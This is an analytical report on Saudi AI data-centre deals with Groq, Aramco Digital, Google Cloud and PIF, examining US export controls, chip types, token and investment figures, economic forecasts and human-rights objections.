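# Saudi AI computing deals before the May 2025 Saudi-US Investment Forum: Groq, Google Cloud and LEAP 2025

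## The Saudi buyers, the chips and the US export rules

Between March 2024 and February 2025, Saudi state-owned companies and funds announced several agreements with American technology companies to run artificial intelligence (AI) in the kingdom. The two most notable involved Groq and Google Cloud. Groq, a Californian chip company, installed machines in a data centre in Dammam and then announced a Saudi commitment of $1.5 billion. Google Cloud planned an AI hub with the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. A much bigger round of deals followed at the Saudi-US Investment Forum in Riyadh in May 2025. Whether the earlier agreements foreshadowed those deals depends on what each party promised, paid for and built.

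The main dates are these:

- 6 March 2024: Aramco Digital, an arm of the state oil company, presents plans for a possible partnership with Groq at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh.
- 12 September 2024: Aramco Digital and Groq announce a partnership to build a data centre.
- October 2024: Google Cloud and the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund, announce their AI hub at the fund's own conference.
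- December 2024: Groq brings a cluster of its chips online in Dammam.
- February 2025: Groq announces the $1.5 billion commitment at LEAP 2025.
- 12 May 2025: Saudi Arabia launches Humain, an AI company that PIF owns.
- 13 May 2025: Saudi and American companies announce their deals at the Riyadh forum.

### The Saudi side

Aramco Digital, Aramco's technology subsidiary, was Groq's first Saudi partner, and PIF was Google's. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology makes policy for the sector and co-organises LEAP. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) developed ALLaM, an Arabic language model included in several of the deals.

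The Saudi buyers all justify their AI projects by Vision 2030, the government's plan to make the economy less dependent on oil. In 2020 SDAIA added a national strategy with targets for investment, specialists and start-ups. Executives who cite Vision 2030 mostly mean localisation, with advanced equipment on Saudi soil and skilled jobs for Saudis. Tareq Amin, then chief executive of Aramco Digital, made that argument for the Groq project in the two companies' joint release (Groq, 2024). None of these aims requires the kingdom to train a leading AI model. A data centre that runs AI models for customers would meet most of them, which may be part of why Groq's offer appealed.

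Announcements cluster at two conferences, LEAP and PIF's Future Investment Initiative, held in Riyadh each autumn, because the Saudi state is both host and customer. Arab News' *Aramco’s tech arm takes the lead as global giants sign deals* (2024) describes one day at LEAP. Aramco Digital presented the Groq plan, along with a joint venture with the Indian firm LTIMindtree and a radio-network centre with Intel. ACES, a Saudi telecoms company, planned to invest $618 million in infrastructure. IBM signed a memorandum with SDAIA, and Ericsson signed another with the Saudi operator Mobily. Conference dates are fixed long in advance and contract negotiations may not finish in time, so the parties tend to sign whatever is ready, often a memorandum.

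### Training, inference and three kinds of chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, included a short primer on AI in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A model is a long series of mathematical operations. Training feeds it large quantities of data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that make some operations count for more than others, until the output improves. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests, which does not change the weights.

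A GPU (graphics processing unit), the general AI chip that Nvidia and AMD sell, has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. It keeps the model's weights in fast memory stacked beside the processor. Nvidia's widely used H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory. The same GPU can both train a model and serve it. Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) also has stacked memory and can do both jobs, but it is more specialised. Its core is a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours, which suits the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of a model's work. At the time of these deals, Google's customers rented TPUs through its cloud.

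Groq's LPU (Language Processing Unit) has no stacked memory. It produces answers quickly because it holds weights on the processor itself, where they can be read very fast, and because software schedules each operation in advance. However, a first-generation LPU holds only about 230 megabytes. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each needs 70 gigabytes, which just fits on one H100 but requires more than 300 LPUs.

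The shortage of memory is far worse for training. The system must store corrections and running averages for every weight, along with intermediate results, which together usually take up several times the size of the model. All the chips must also exchange updates after every step, so a frontier training run is a single job that links tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that a cluster equal to about 40,000 H100s was already a generation behind what the most advanced models would need at the start of 2025.

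Inference is much easier to divide up. Each group of chips holding a copy of the model can work alone, so an operator can open with a few racks and add more as customers arrive. According to Groq's *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-Powered Economy* (2025), the Dammam cluster came online in eight days. Groq called this "installation", so the eight days presumably exclude the building and its power supply. The site could do useful work without being able to produce a rival to the leading American models. At LEAP 2025 the partners ran ALLaM, reasoning models and Arabic speech software live, and by then Groq was selling capacity in Dammam to customers worldwide.

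### What Washington required

When Aramco Digital presented its Groq plan, exporters had needed a US licence to ship an advanced AI chip to Saudi Arabia for less than four months. The first controls, in October 2022, applied to China and Macau. The bureau extended them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which appeared in the Federal Register on 25 October 2023 and took effect on 17 November. (The bureau's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), gives 16 November. The Federal Register has the legal text.)

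The extension covered the bureau's Country Groups D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes). It applied to Saudi Arabia because the kingdom is in D:4, where the bureau's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) already listed it. A client note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), names Saudi Arabia among the countries affected.

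The bureau's stated reason was that chips sold to these countries might be diverted to China. Officials were therefore to presume approval for Saudi applications unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. That standard was fairly favorable, but each sale still had to wait for a decision in Washington.

The US export rules made no exception for inference chips. The main test is a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the higher controlled class. An H100 scores about 15,800. Groq advertised 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its first-generation LPU, which gives a score of 6,000. The licence requirement also depends on the chip's destination, so Google would have needed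 permission to put its own most powerful chips in a Saudi data centre.

In October 2024 the bureau opened a second route, under which it could approve a data centre in advance so that its suppliers did not need a licence for each shipment. In January 2025 the bureau issued a framework commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect on 13 January and appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May.

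The rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the most capable chips and sorted countries into what commentators called tiers. The United States and 18 close partners got the easiest terms. Macau and the arms-embargoed countries stayed under the existing strict controls. Saudi Arabia was in the remaining group, where each country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The bureau could double that if a government gave suitable security assurances. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule as partly a response to growing Saudi and Emirati interest in AI exports.

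There were ways past the allocation, and they suited the two Saudi projects differently:

- A small order needed no licence. Each owner could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, which is about 1,700 H100s or nearly 4,500 first-generation LPUs.
- A Saudi data-centre company could apply for "national validated end user" status. Its own ceiling would then rise from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to just over 5 billion in 2027, about 320,000 H100s.
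- An American cloud company could apply for "universal" status and build in most of the world. It had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the partner group.

Chips that went to validated companies did not count against the country's allocation, according to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). For this reason, the Gulf business outlet AGBI was positive about the rule in *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities* (2025), citing the Google–PIF agreement as one that already followed this model. The agreement's structure does seem to fit, with an American company running the machines for a Saudi partner, though Google would still have had to apply and qualify.

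Critics thought the rule would backfire. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts Saudi Arabia among the economies the rule would hurt and warns that it gave such countries a reason to lean towards open-source AI, where China is strong. On 13 May 2025, the day of the Riyadh forum and two days before the compliance date, the bureau published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it later.

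The web version of the announcement describes the department as "announcing" a rescission, while a PDF dated 12 May describes it as "initiating" one, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The department told the auditors that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished repealing it. It had not done so by mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

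Both the 2023 rule and the Diffusion Rule required a licence to export chips to Saudi Arabia, so the confusion over which applied matters less for those exports. In May 2026 the bureau reminded exporters that the older regulations remained in place, according to Miller & Chevalier. The allocation, however, disappeared in practice. Nvidia and the chip company Cerebras later received licences to supply Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, reportedly on condition of matching investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

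The Emirates have since gained easier access to US chips than Saudi Arabia. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) describes a July 2026 rule that took the country off the missile list and let named Emirati parties receive certain advanced chips without a licence. The bureau's current country table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, reflects that change and still lists Saudi Arabia in Group D.

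The cap never bound any of the Saudi deals. Groq in 2024 and the buyers of May 2025 faced the same basic licence requirement. Between January and May 2025, anyone planning a large Saudi site also faced the prospect of the cap, which was then dropped.

### From memorandum to machine

Press releases use "agreement", "partnership" and "investment" for very different things. Five steps need keeping apart:

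| Step | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | The parties intend to pursue a project, usually with no duty to spend | A signing or joint announcement |
| Commitment | Someone announces a sum they intend to spend, with or without a binding contract behind it | A named sum and a named payer |
| Contract | The parties owe each other definite goods, services or money | A purchase order, published terms or a company filing |
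| Payment | Money changes hands | Accounts, or confirmation from the recipient |
| Operating machine | Installed chips answer requests | Customers using them, or an outside measurement |

The Diffusion Rule would have enforced the distinction between the second step and the third. It required exporters to attach a purchase order or an equally firm contract to a licence application, stating the actual volume. The contract could be conditional on the licence being granted, but a memorandum was not enough.

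Projects do not always go through the steps in order. Groq's cluster in Dammam was running two months before the $1.5 billion commitment. The same deal can also appear at more than one step and at more than one event. JPT's *Aramco Signs MOUs Worth Up to $90 Billion* (2025) reports nearly three dozen memoranda that Aramco announced on 13 May 2025, with no value for any single one. One of the partners, the American gas exporter NextDecade, had signed a preliminary agreement with Aramco in June 2024 and had already announced the resulting sales contract in April 2025.

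## Groq and Aramco Digital: the Dammam data centre and the $1.5 billion commitment

The Groq project began with a memorandum at LEAP 2024. Arab News described it as a "potential partnership" to build the world's largest AI computing centre. Amin called it a dream, and Arab News reported no price, site or opening date.

In September, on the sidelines of the Global AI Summit in Riyadh, the partners announced plans for the world's largest inference data centre. Aramco Digital intended to rent out the computing power through nawat, its online marketplace, so that developers could use the chips without buying them. It would also need inference for its own product, NourOS, an AI operating system that office workers would control in ordinary language, as Ismail reported in *Aramco Digital, Groq partner to deploy AI in Saudi Arabia* (2024).

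Groq had commercial reasons to build in Saudi Arabia. The Circuit's *Groq joins with Aramco to build data center and AI regional hub* (2024) lists low energy costs, available land and access to 4 billion people in the wider region. Mark Heaps, Groq's chief tech evangelist, also stressed cheap electricity in an interview with the trade publication DCD (2025), and said the site would do "no training whatsoever". Ian Andrew, Groq's chief revenue officer, said in Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia to be global kingpin of AI grunt work* that Saudi government and industry wanted to use AI without sending their data abroad.

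The centre's two purposes, keeping Saudi data in the country and selling inference to Europe, may compete for the same chips. Amrik Sangha, a lawyer who advises technology companies on Gulf data centres, told Computer Weekly that the region had no capacity to spare for customers elsewhere. He said Gulf countries more often run their own services on machines abroad. Andrew, however, described requests reaching the Saudi site from Europe and North Africa, because Groq's network tends to use a nearby data centre. Both could be right early on, before Saudi demand had caught up with the supply of chips.

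There was also some talk of making LPUs in the kingdom, but the idea seems to have gone no further than a speech at the September summit by Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder and then chief executive. The Gulf business magazine MEED noted that he gave no scope, capacity or timeline for local manufacturing. The words it quotes, "We will develop compute capacity here", could equally refer to a data centre. The only completed step he mentioned was an office in Riyadh. In a release that week, and again in February 2025, Groq described LPUs as designed and manufactured in North America.

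### How many tokens?

The partners' targets for the data centre reached the public in at least three versions that week. Saudi Gazette's *Aramco Digital, Groq Partner to build world's largest AI Inferencing Data Center* (2024) gives rates per second where Groq's release gives totals per day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the rates convert as follows:

| Source | Deadline | Target as published | Tokens a day |
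|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | End of 2024 | Billions a day | Billions |
| Saudi Gazette | End of 2024 | 5.28 million a second | 456 billion |
| Ismail | End of March 2025 | 25 million a second | 2.2 trillion |
| Groq | 2025 | Hundreds of billions a day | Hundreds of billions |
| Saudi Gazette | 2025 | 53 million a second | 4.6 trillion |
| Ismail | None | 1 billion a second | 86 trillion |

If "billions" means about 5 billion, Saudi Gazette's target for the end of 2024 is roughly 90 times Groq's. If "hundreds of billions" means about 500 billion, the two targets for 2025 differ by a factor of about nine.

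The two sets of figures could be consistent if the rates are peak capacity and the daily totals are expected traffic. Groq would then have been planning to run its first cluster at about 1 per cent of capacity and the 2025 site at about 11 per cent. That's possible for a new service, which needs spare capacity for busy moments and takes time to find customers. But loose drafting seems at least as likely, because both sources describe the figures as what the facility "will process", and the rates grow tenfold while the daily totals grow about a hundredfold.

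The targets would be hard to check even if they agreed. None of the three sources names a model, and the same chips produce far more tokens a second from a small model than from a large one. A company's total can also include the tokens that customers send, which take less work to process than those the model generates. *Groq raises US$1.5 billion as Saudi Arabia invests in AI* (Clarke, 2025) gives Groq's speed on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2 as over 300 tokens a second for each user. At that speed, 5.28 million tokens a second would serve about 17,600 users at once.

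Ismail also reported that the billion-token target would take more than 600 megawatts of power. At the same ratio, the first stage, 5.28 million tokens a second, would need about 3 megawatts, and the second, 53 million, about 32. A start-up with a rich partner could plausibly build those two stages, but the last would need as much power as only the largest AI sites use.

### The cluster in Dammam

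In December 2024 Groq loaded hundreds of racks onto several Boeing 747s bound for Saudi Arabia, according to Middle East AI News' *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Staff from both companies worked through the holiday season to set up the racks in Dammam. The same outlet reported "tens of thousands" of LPUs in the shipment, but the usual figure for the first cluster, which Clarke also gives, is 19,000. That many LPUs have enough memory for about 60 copies of a model the size of Llama 2 70B, at one byte per weight.

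Although the installation was reported to have taken eight days, DCD quotes a LinkedIn post in which Ross said Groq had built the cluster in 51 days. The shorter figure probably covers only the work on site, while the longer one includes preparation and shipping. Both are quick, but it is less clear that the site was serving customers by New Year, as the September plan required. Groq's later announcement of its role with Humain dates the start of traffic from Dammam to February 2025. The partners installed the machines in 2024, but there is no sign that the site was processing billions of customers' tokens a day before the year ended.

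Accounts differ on who paid for this first stage. The Circuit reported that Groq would build with funding from Aramco, and Heaps told DCD that Aramco Digital and Saudi Arabia were able to fund the project. Andrew told Computer Weekly that Groq had already spent its own money on the cluster, but he would not disclose the total. The two sides may have shared the cost, for instance if Groq supplied the chips and Aramco supplied the building and power, but neither has published a breakdown.

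By the time of the February announcement, the partners had stopped describing the project as the largest in the world. Groq called the December cluster the largest in the region. Andrew said Saudi Arabia would be the largest part of Groq's own network, a much weaker claim. Computer Weekly wrote that the partners had "quietly dropped" the earlier ambition.

### What kind of money was the $1.5 billion?

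Accounts of the $1.5 billion differed from the start. Groq called it a commitment from the kingdom for "expanded delivery" of its inference infrastructure. The communications ministry (MCIT) listed it in *Saudi Arabia Solidifies Its Position as a Regional and Global Hub* (2025) as an investment announced by Groq and Aramco Digital, which makes Groq, the apparent recipient, one of the investors. Clarke wrote that Groq had "raised" the money, as if it were a funding round.

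A funding round is the least likely of these. Investors had valued Groq at $2.8 billion in August 2024. At that price, $1.5 billion of new shares would have given Saudi Arabia about 35 per cent of the company. Groq would presumably have announced such a stake, but it announced neither a stake nor a new valuation. When it raised $750 million in September 2025, it named ten investors, including BlackRock, Samsung and Cisco, and none was Saudi (Groq, 2025). Saudi Arabia could still have a small or undisclosed holding.

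A purchase fits the evidence better than an investment. "Delivery" is a word for goods. The South Korean newspaper Business Korea called the agreement a supply deal, according to TrendForce's *Groq Cuts 2025 Revenue Projection by USD 1.5B* (2025). The strongest evidence is that Groq was trying to raise between $300 million and $500 million in mid-2025 to fulfil its Saudi contracts, according to Middle East AI News' *Groq seeks $500 million to fulfil Saudi orders* (2025), which relayed a report from unnamed sources. Suppliers often need to raise money when they must build equipment before the customer pays for it, but a company with $1.5 billion of fresh capital would have had little need to.

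But the deal differed from an ordinary hardware sale because Groq kept running the Dammam machines and selling their output through GroqCloud, its online service, while Aramco Digital planned to sell access through nawat. If Aramco paid for chips that Groq then used to earn money, the two would probably share the revenue, which would also explain why one side could call the sum a commitment and the other an investment. This is only an inference, because Groq mentions no revenue split in its announcements. The Saudi side most probably agreed to pay for computing capacity in stages and left Groq to operate it.

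The $1.5 billion also may not all have been for expansion. Andrew told Computer Weekly that the money came on top of what Groq had already spent, but in the Humain announcement Groq appears to count the existing data centre as part of the commitment.

Groq told Reuters that it would receive the funds during 2025 and use them to expand the Dammam site (Sophia and Nellis, 2025, *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia*). It also told Reuters that it had obtained the US export licences it needed to ship its chips there, but did not say how many chips they covered. Groq therefore seems to have cleared the main legal obstacle before the announcement, at least for the shipments it was then planning.

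Andrew told Computer Weekly that the Saudi sites would probably have "over 3.5 million LPUs" over the course of 2025, though he said this was a rough calculation. That is more than 180 times the 19,000 LPUs in the first cluster. The $1.5 billion can hardly have covered that many, since even if all of it went on LPUs, it would come to about $430 for each one, including its share of the servers, racks and cabling.

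Groq's earlier plans imply a much higher price per chip. Computer Weekly reported that when Groq raised $640 million in August 2024, it planned to add about 100,000 LPUs, or one for every $6,400. At that rate, $1.5 billion would pay for about 230,000. The comparison is crude, because Groq also had to fund salaries and chip development, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 15 for Andrew's figure of 3.5 million LPUs to be right. That many LPUs would also have been more than 25 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year allocation for Saudi Arabia. For both reasons, the figure is best ignored. Expanding to a few hundred thousand chips would still have made the cluster more than ten times its original size.

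### Humain and the shrinking forecast

Groq's Saudi partner changed within months. After Humain launched in May 2025, with Amin as its chief executive, Groq announced that it was an "official inference provider" for Humain. The announcement gives no volume, price or duration. In August the two companies deployed OpenAI's new open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Semafor's *HUMAIN deploys OpenAI’s new models with Groq* (2025). Semafor also quoted Amin's claim that a Saudi centre for training or inference would cost about 30 per cent less to own and run than one anywhere else.

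In late July 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Groq had cut its revenue projections months after giving them to investors. The forecast for 2025 fell from more than $2 billion to about $500 million. Groq had shared the higher figure around the time of the Saudi agreement, according to Techzine's *Groq aims to raise $600 million in new investment round*.

Groq cut its 2025 revenue forecast by $1.5 billion, the same amount as the Saudi commitment. Only weeks earlier, Middle East AI News had reported that Groq expected about $500 million in 2025 from its Saudi data-centre business alone. That report casts doubt on the idea that Groq had counted the whole commitment as 2025 revenue and then removed it. If both reports are right, Groq expected almost all its 2025 revenue to come from the kingdom. The Saudi estimate may also have fallen between the two reports, or both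 may describe the same $500 million. In each case, Groq depended heavily on a single customer.

A Groq spokesperson told The Information that the company had moved some projected revenue to 2026 because it lacked data-centre capacity (buildings with power and cooling). TrendForce relayed two other explanations. Industry sources told Business Korea that the Saudi deal had probably been delayed, and The Information found that Saudi Arabia had started to import Nvidia and AMD chips after signing with Groq, which increased competition for space in the region's data centres. Computer Weekly reported that Aramco had also made a deal in 2024 to use chips from Cerebras, Groq's closest rival, for training as well as inference.

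The three explanations are compatible, and the third may have caused the other two. If the kingdom was short of finished data centres and had begun buying GPUs, a supplier of inference chips might well have had to wait. However, none of the sources shows that a Saudi official chose to give Groq's space to Nvidia.

Groq's chief operating officer suggested there might have been a misunderstanding, Techzine reported, but the spokesperson's statement more or less confirms the cut. "Moved to 2026" also understated the shortfall. Groq told investors to expect $1.2 billion in 2026 and $1.9 billion in 2027, according to TrendForce. Its new forecasts for 2025 and 2026 added up to $1.7 billion, less than it had once expected from 2025 alone, so some of the missing revenue had been delayed by more than a year or was no longer expected.

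Investors nevertheless valued Groq at $6.9 billion in the September 2025 funding round, about two and a half times its valuation a year earlier.

### After the Nvidia licence

In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's chip technology and hired Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra, and other engineers. *Groq’s $650M raise* (The Next Web, 2026) puts the deal's reported value at around $20 billion, while *Groq targets $650 million fundraise after Nvidia licensing deal, Axios reports* (Rooprai, 2026) puts it at $17 billion. Either figure is more than ten times the $1.5 billion Saudi commitment. In March 2026 Nvidia launched the Groq 3 LPX, an inference system based on the licensed designs.

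The remaining company was a cloud business with data centres, software and new management. In June, Groq (2026) announced that it had raised $650 million to expand this business, partly by installing Nvidia's LPX at its sites. In August, Groq (2026) raised another $350 million, with Nvidia due to take part, and promised customers clusters of Nvidia hardware for training as well as inference. Although Aramco Digital had chosen a challenger to Nvidia, any expansion in Dammam would now probably use Nvidia equipment.

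The August round valued Groq at $3.5 billion, half its valuation a year earlier, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Groq Valuation Halves to $3.5bn in $350m Funding Round* (2026). EconoTimes' *Groq Executive Chairman Pitches $8 Billion Pre-Money Series B Valuation* (2026) reported that by November the company's executive chairman, Alex Davis, was discussing a further round with investors at a pre-money valuation of $8 billion.

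It is unclear what became of the Saudi agreement. Rooprai relayed a report that Groq's existing shareholders would collect the rest of the Nvidia money and could then invest in a new company. The June announcement came from "Groq, Inc." and the August one from "Groq LLC", which called its funding a Series A, the usual name for a start-up's first large round. The change may be only paperwork, but neither announcement mentions the $1.5 billion or identifies which company would now have to deliver the remaining capacity and collect payment for it.

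Groq and Aramco have not said publicly how much of the $1.5 billion Saudi Arabia paid. Groq also didn't confirm in its 2026 funding announcements that the Dammam data centre is still running. It says it has 13 data centres across North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia-Pacific, but doesn't name them. Dammam is probably one of them, but Groq doesn't say how many chips are there or how much traffic they handle.

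The Saudi project's capacity can't have exceeded Groq's total, which in August 2026 was 54 megawatts across all 13 sites. That is less than a tenth of what the partners' billion-token plan would have needed in Saudi Arabia alone.

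## Google Cloud and the Public Investment Fund: the planned AI hub

Google already had data centres in Dammam, whereas Groq had to fly its machines in. On 15 November 2023, Google Cloud opened a cloud region there, a group of data centres that serves nearby customers (Google Cloud, 2023). The AI hub that Google later planned with the Public Investment Fund would expand that region.

Google's first Saudi partner, like Groq's, was Aramco. Alphabet, Google's parent company, began talks with the oil company in early 2018 about a joint venture that would build several data centres and list on the stock exchange, according to the trade site Data Center Dynamics. The agreement they signed in December 2020 looks narrower. It gave Google regulatory clearance to open a cloud region, according to Fortune's *Google's Aramco deal risks irking staff over oil, Saudi politics* (2020). Aramco got a role in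 selling Google's services, because organisations in the kingdom that want Google's cloud platform on its own have to buy it through CNTXT, a joint venture between Aramco and the software company Cognite.

### Objections to storing data in the kingdom

In January 2021, the digital rights group Access Now and a Canadian legal clinic asked Google what data it would hold in the kingdom and what access the government would have. In February, Human Rights Watch asked how Google would vet staff and handle requests that were legal in Saudi Arabia but violated human rights standards. In May, a joint statement by 32 organisations and seven individuals, *Saudi Arabia* (Human Rights Watch, 2021), called on Google to halt the project.

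The signatories feared that Saudi authorities could get the data either through a formal demand under Saudi law, which Google would know about and could refuse, or by bypassing the company. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two Twitter employees with spying for Saudi Arabia by looking up dissidents' private information. In April 2021 Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, whom Saudi authorities had identified as the author of an anonymous Twitter account, received a 20-year sentence for his online criticism.

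The signatories wanted Google to consult affected groups, publish a summary of its human rights assessment, and say which kinds of government requests it would refuse. Access Now's *Saudi’s human rights track record says it all* also demands that Google protect its staff from pressure to exceed their authorised access, the remedy that best fits the Twitter case.

Google had already replied in February 2021 that it had acted on the findings of "an independent human rights assessment", according to Access Now (2021). It did not publish the assessment or say what action it had taken, according to Data Center Dynamics' *39 human rights groups call on Google to cancel Saudi Arabian*. The campaign group SumOfUs then submitted a shareholder proposal asking Alphabet's board to commission an assessment of its plans for cloud centres in countries with poor human rights records, according to Access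 Now. Outsiders cannot check what precautions Google took, though it may well have taken sensible ones, such as limiting what local staff can see.

In May 2024 Google Cloud introduced "Sovereign Controls by CNTXT" for customers in Dammam who must meet Saudi rules on control of their data. The controls help a bank or ministry worried about foreign access, but they do much less for someone who fears the Saudi state, which controls one of CNTXT's two parent companies. Google did not mention human rights in either of its later announcements about the hub.

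### The agreement of October 2024

Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, and Yasir Al-Rumayyan, PIF's governor, signed the hub agreement on 30 October 2024. Google Cloud (2024) said the site would be near Dammam and have the newest TPUs and GPUs, along with Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications. Google had already made Vertex AI available in its Dammam region in May 2024, so the chips would be the main addition.

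The two sides also planned joint research on Arabic language models and Saudi-specific applications. They promised only to "explore" improving the Arabic of Gemini, Google's main family of models, by adding more Arabic data. They said training programmes would reach "millions of students and professionals", although Al-Rumayyan spoke of "upskilling thousands" in the same release. Google had trained about 19,000 people in Saudi Arabia between 2022 and the opening of its Dammam cloud region, so reaching millions would take a very different kind of programme, perhaps mostly short online courses.

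The partnership depended on regulatory approvals. Google and PIF did not say whose, but they would have needed at least a US export licence. They also gave no price, power capacity, number of chips or opening date. The National's *Google's new AI hub in Saudi Arabia to focus on localised apps* (2024) noted the lack of an investment figure. The October agreement was vaguer than the Groq project, which had named a token target and a deadline.

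Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the Middle East Institute in Washington, gave the most specific account of the terms. In *Beyond oil* (2024), he wrote that PIF would pay for the data centre, Google would operate it, and both would market Google's AI services to customers in the region. He contrasted this with Microsoft's deal with the Emirati company G42, which he thought might involve developing new AI together. He wrote that Google would sell its ordinary commercial services and would not hand over model weights.

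Soliman cites no source for these terms. He says the partners would not create AI technology together, which seems to conflict with their announcement of joint research on Arabic models. Perhaps PIF was to supply Arabic text and Google was to train the models, in which case PIF could help improve Gemini without ever holding a copy. That would suit the US government but leave Saudi Arabia as dependent on Google as before.

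### The $71 billion forecast

In the summary of their press release, Google and PIF said they expected the hub to add $71 billion to Saudi GDP over eight years, but in the body they said only that it "could." The figure comes from "preliminary research" that Google Cloud commissioned from Access Partnership, a technology policy consultancy in London.

The $71 billion is the sum of the extra GDP in each of the eight years. It averages just under $9 billion a year, or about 0.8 per cent of a Saudi economy of roughly $1.1 trillion. That is still a large amount for one data-centre project. The partners gave no start date for the eight years, and Access Partnership does not appear to have published its method.

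The consultancy did publish a summary of an earlier study for Google, on the original cloud region. Access Partnership's *Google Cloud Region* (2023) counts three kinds of benefit:

- spending on building and running Google's infrastructure
- revenue for Google's business partners
- wider gains from businesses and public bodies becoming more productive by using the cloud

That study forecast $109 billion between 2024 and 2030, but in gross economic output, not GDP. Gross output counts every sale, including sales between businesses, while GDP counts only the value added at each stage. If a Saudi firm buys $60 of local computing to make a product it sells for $100, gross output rises by $160 and GDP by at most $100. The $109 billion and the $71 billion therefore can't be added together or compared directly. Access Partnership also described the $109 billion as 10 per cent of Saudi GDP in 2022,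 which compares seven years of gross output with one year of GDP.

If Access Partnership used the same three channels for the hub, most of the $71 billion would have to come from productivity, because much of the cost of an AI data centre goes on chips, which Saudi Arabia would import, and imports add nothing to its GDP. Productivity is the hardest of the three to attribute to one project. A Saudi hospital that uses AI to schedule operations might gain from the hub, but it might have gained as much from Groq's cluster in Dammam, another cloud company, or the Google region that was already open. A forecast that credits the hub with all such gains is too high, and without the method it is impossible to tell how far the consultancy corrected for this.

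A later report, Public First's *Saudi Arabia's AI Future*, gives the hub's contribution as 266 billion riyals over eight years. That is the same $71 billion at the fixed exchange rate of 3.75 riyals to the dollar, so it is not a second estimate.

### What changed in May 2025

On 13 May 2025, the day of the Riyadh forum, Google Cloud (2025) announced the "advancement" of the partnership. The two announcements compare as follows:

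| | October 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No figure | $10 billion, jointly from Google Cloud and PIF |
| Launch partner | None named | Humain |
| Google's models | Gemini, with possible work on its Arabic | Gemini, Imagen (images) and Veo (video) |
| Forecast for Saudi Arabia | $71 billion of GDP over eight years | "Substantial" benefits, no figure |
| Forecast for the United States | None | $35 billion of benefit and 11,000 jobs by 2040; $20 billion of revenue for American companies |
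| Regulatory approval | A condition | Not mentioned |
| Power, chip numbers, opening date | Not given | Not given |

The $10 billion was the most important addition because it turned a general agreement on the hub into a commitment with a named sum, more than six times what Groq had announced in February. But Google and PIF did not say how they would split the cost or over how many years they would spend the money. If Soliman was right that PIF was to fund the data centre, Google might have been supplying the chips, or its share might have been small, and either arrangement could be described as "joint".

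AI data centres cost very roughly $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, including chips, so the announced budget of $10 billion would pay for about 170 to 290 megawatts. That is more than twice the existing capacity of all data centres in Dammam and neighbouring Khobar, which Data Center Post, a trade site, puts at 60 to 70 megawatts.

Google named Humain as launch partner one day after the company was created, but did not explain what Humain would do. In the announcement, Google no longer mentioned the Arabic research or the condition of regulatory approval, though the omission does not show that the approvals had been granted. Porat thanked the Trump administration and the Saudi leadership for "enabling strong execution", but she did not mention a licence.

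The main beneficiary in the headline figures also changed, from Saudi Arabia in October to the United States in May. Access Partnership, again commissioned by Google Cloud, forecast the American benefits and jobs. Spread over the 15 years to 2040, $35 billion is about $2.3 billion a year, less than 0.01 per cent of the American economy. Google did not define "economic benefit" or give a period for the $20 billion of revenue.

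The hub itself does not explain the change. According to figures Google commissioned, Saudi Arabia would gain twice as much as the United States in about half the time. Both forecasts could be true, because trade can benefit both sides, but they partly conflict. Much of the $20 billion would come from customers in the kingdom paying American companies for AI services, which are imports for Saudi Arabia.

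The most likely reason for the new emphasis is President Trump's visit to Riyadh that day, when both governments wanted deals that looked good for American workers. The consultancy Teneo had distributed the October text in the United States for PIF, as a copy filed with the US Justice Department shows (PIF (2024)). That text did not mention American jobs, so an American readership alone would not explain the change.

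### Oil and emissions

Google employees had objected to work for the oil industry before the Aramco agreement, Fortune reported in 2020. That year, after a Greenpeace report on technology companies' contracts with oil producers, Google said it would stop supplying AI services to oil and gas firms but would still sell them cloud computing, according to Maddyness. *Google inks deal for Saudi AI hub as emissions grow* (Hiar, 2024) describes a narrower pledge to stop developing AI programs that help with oil drilling.

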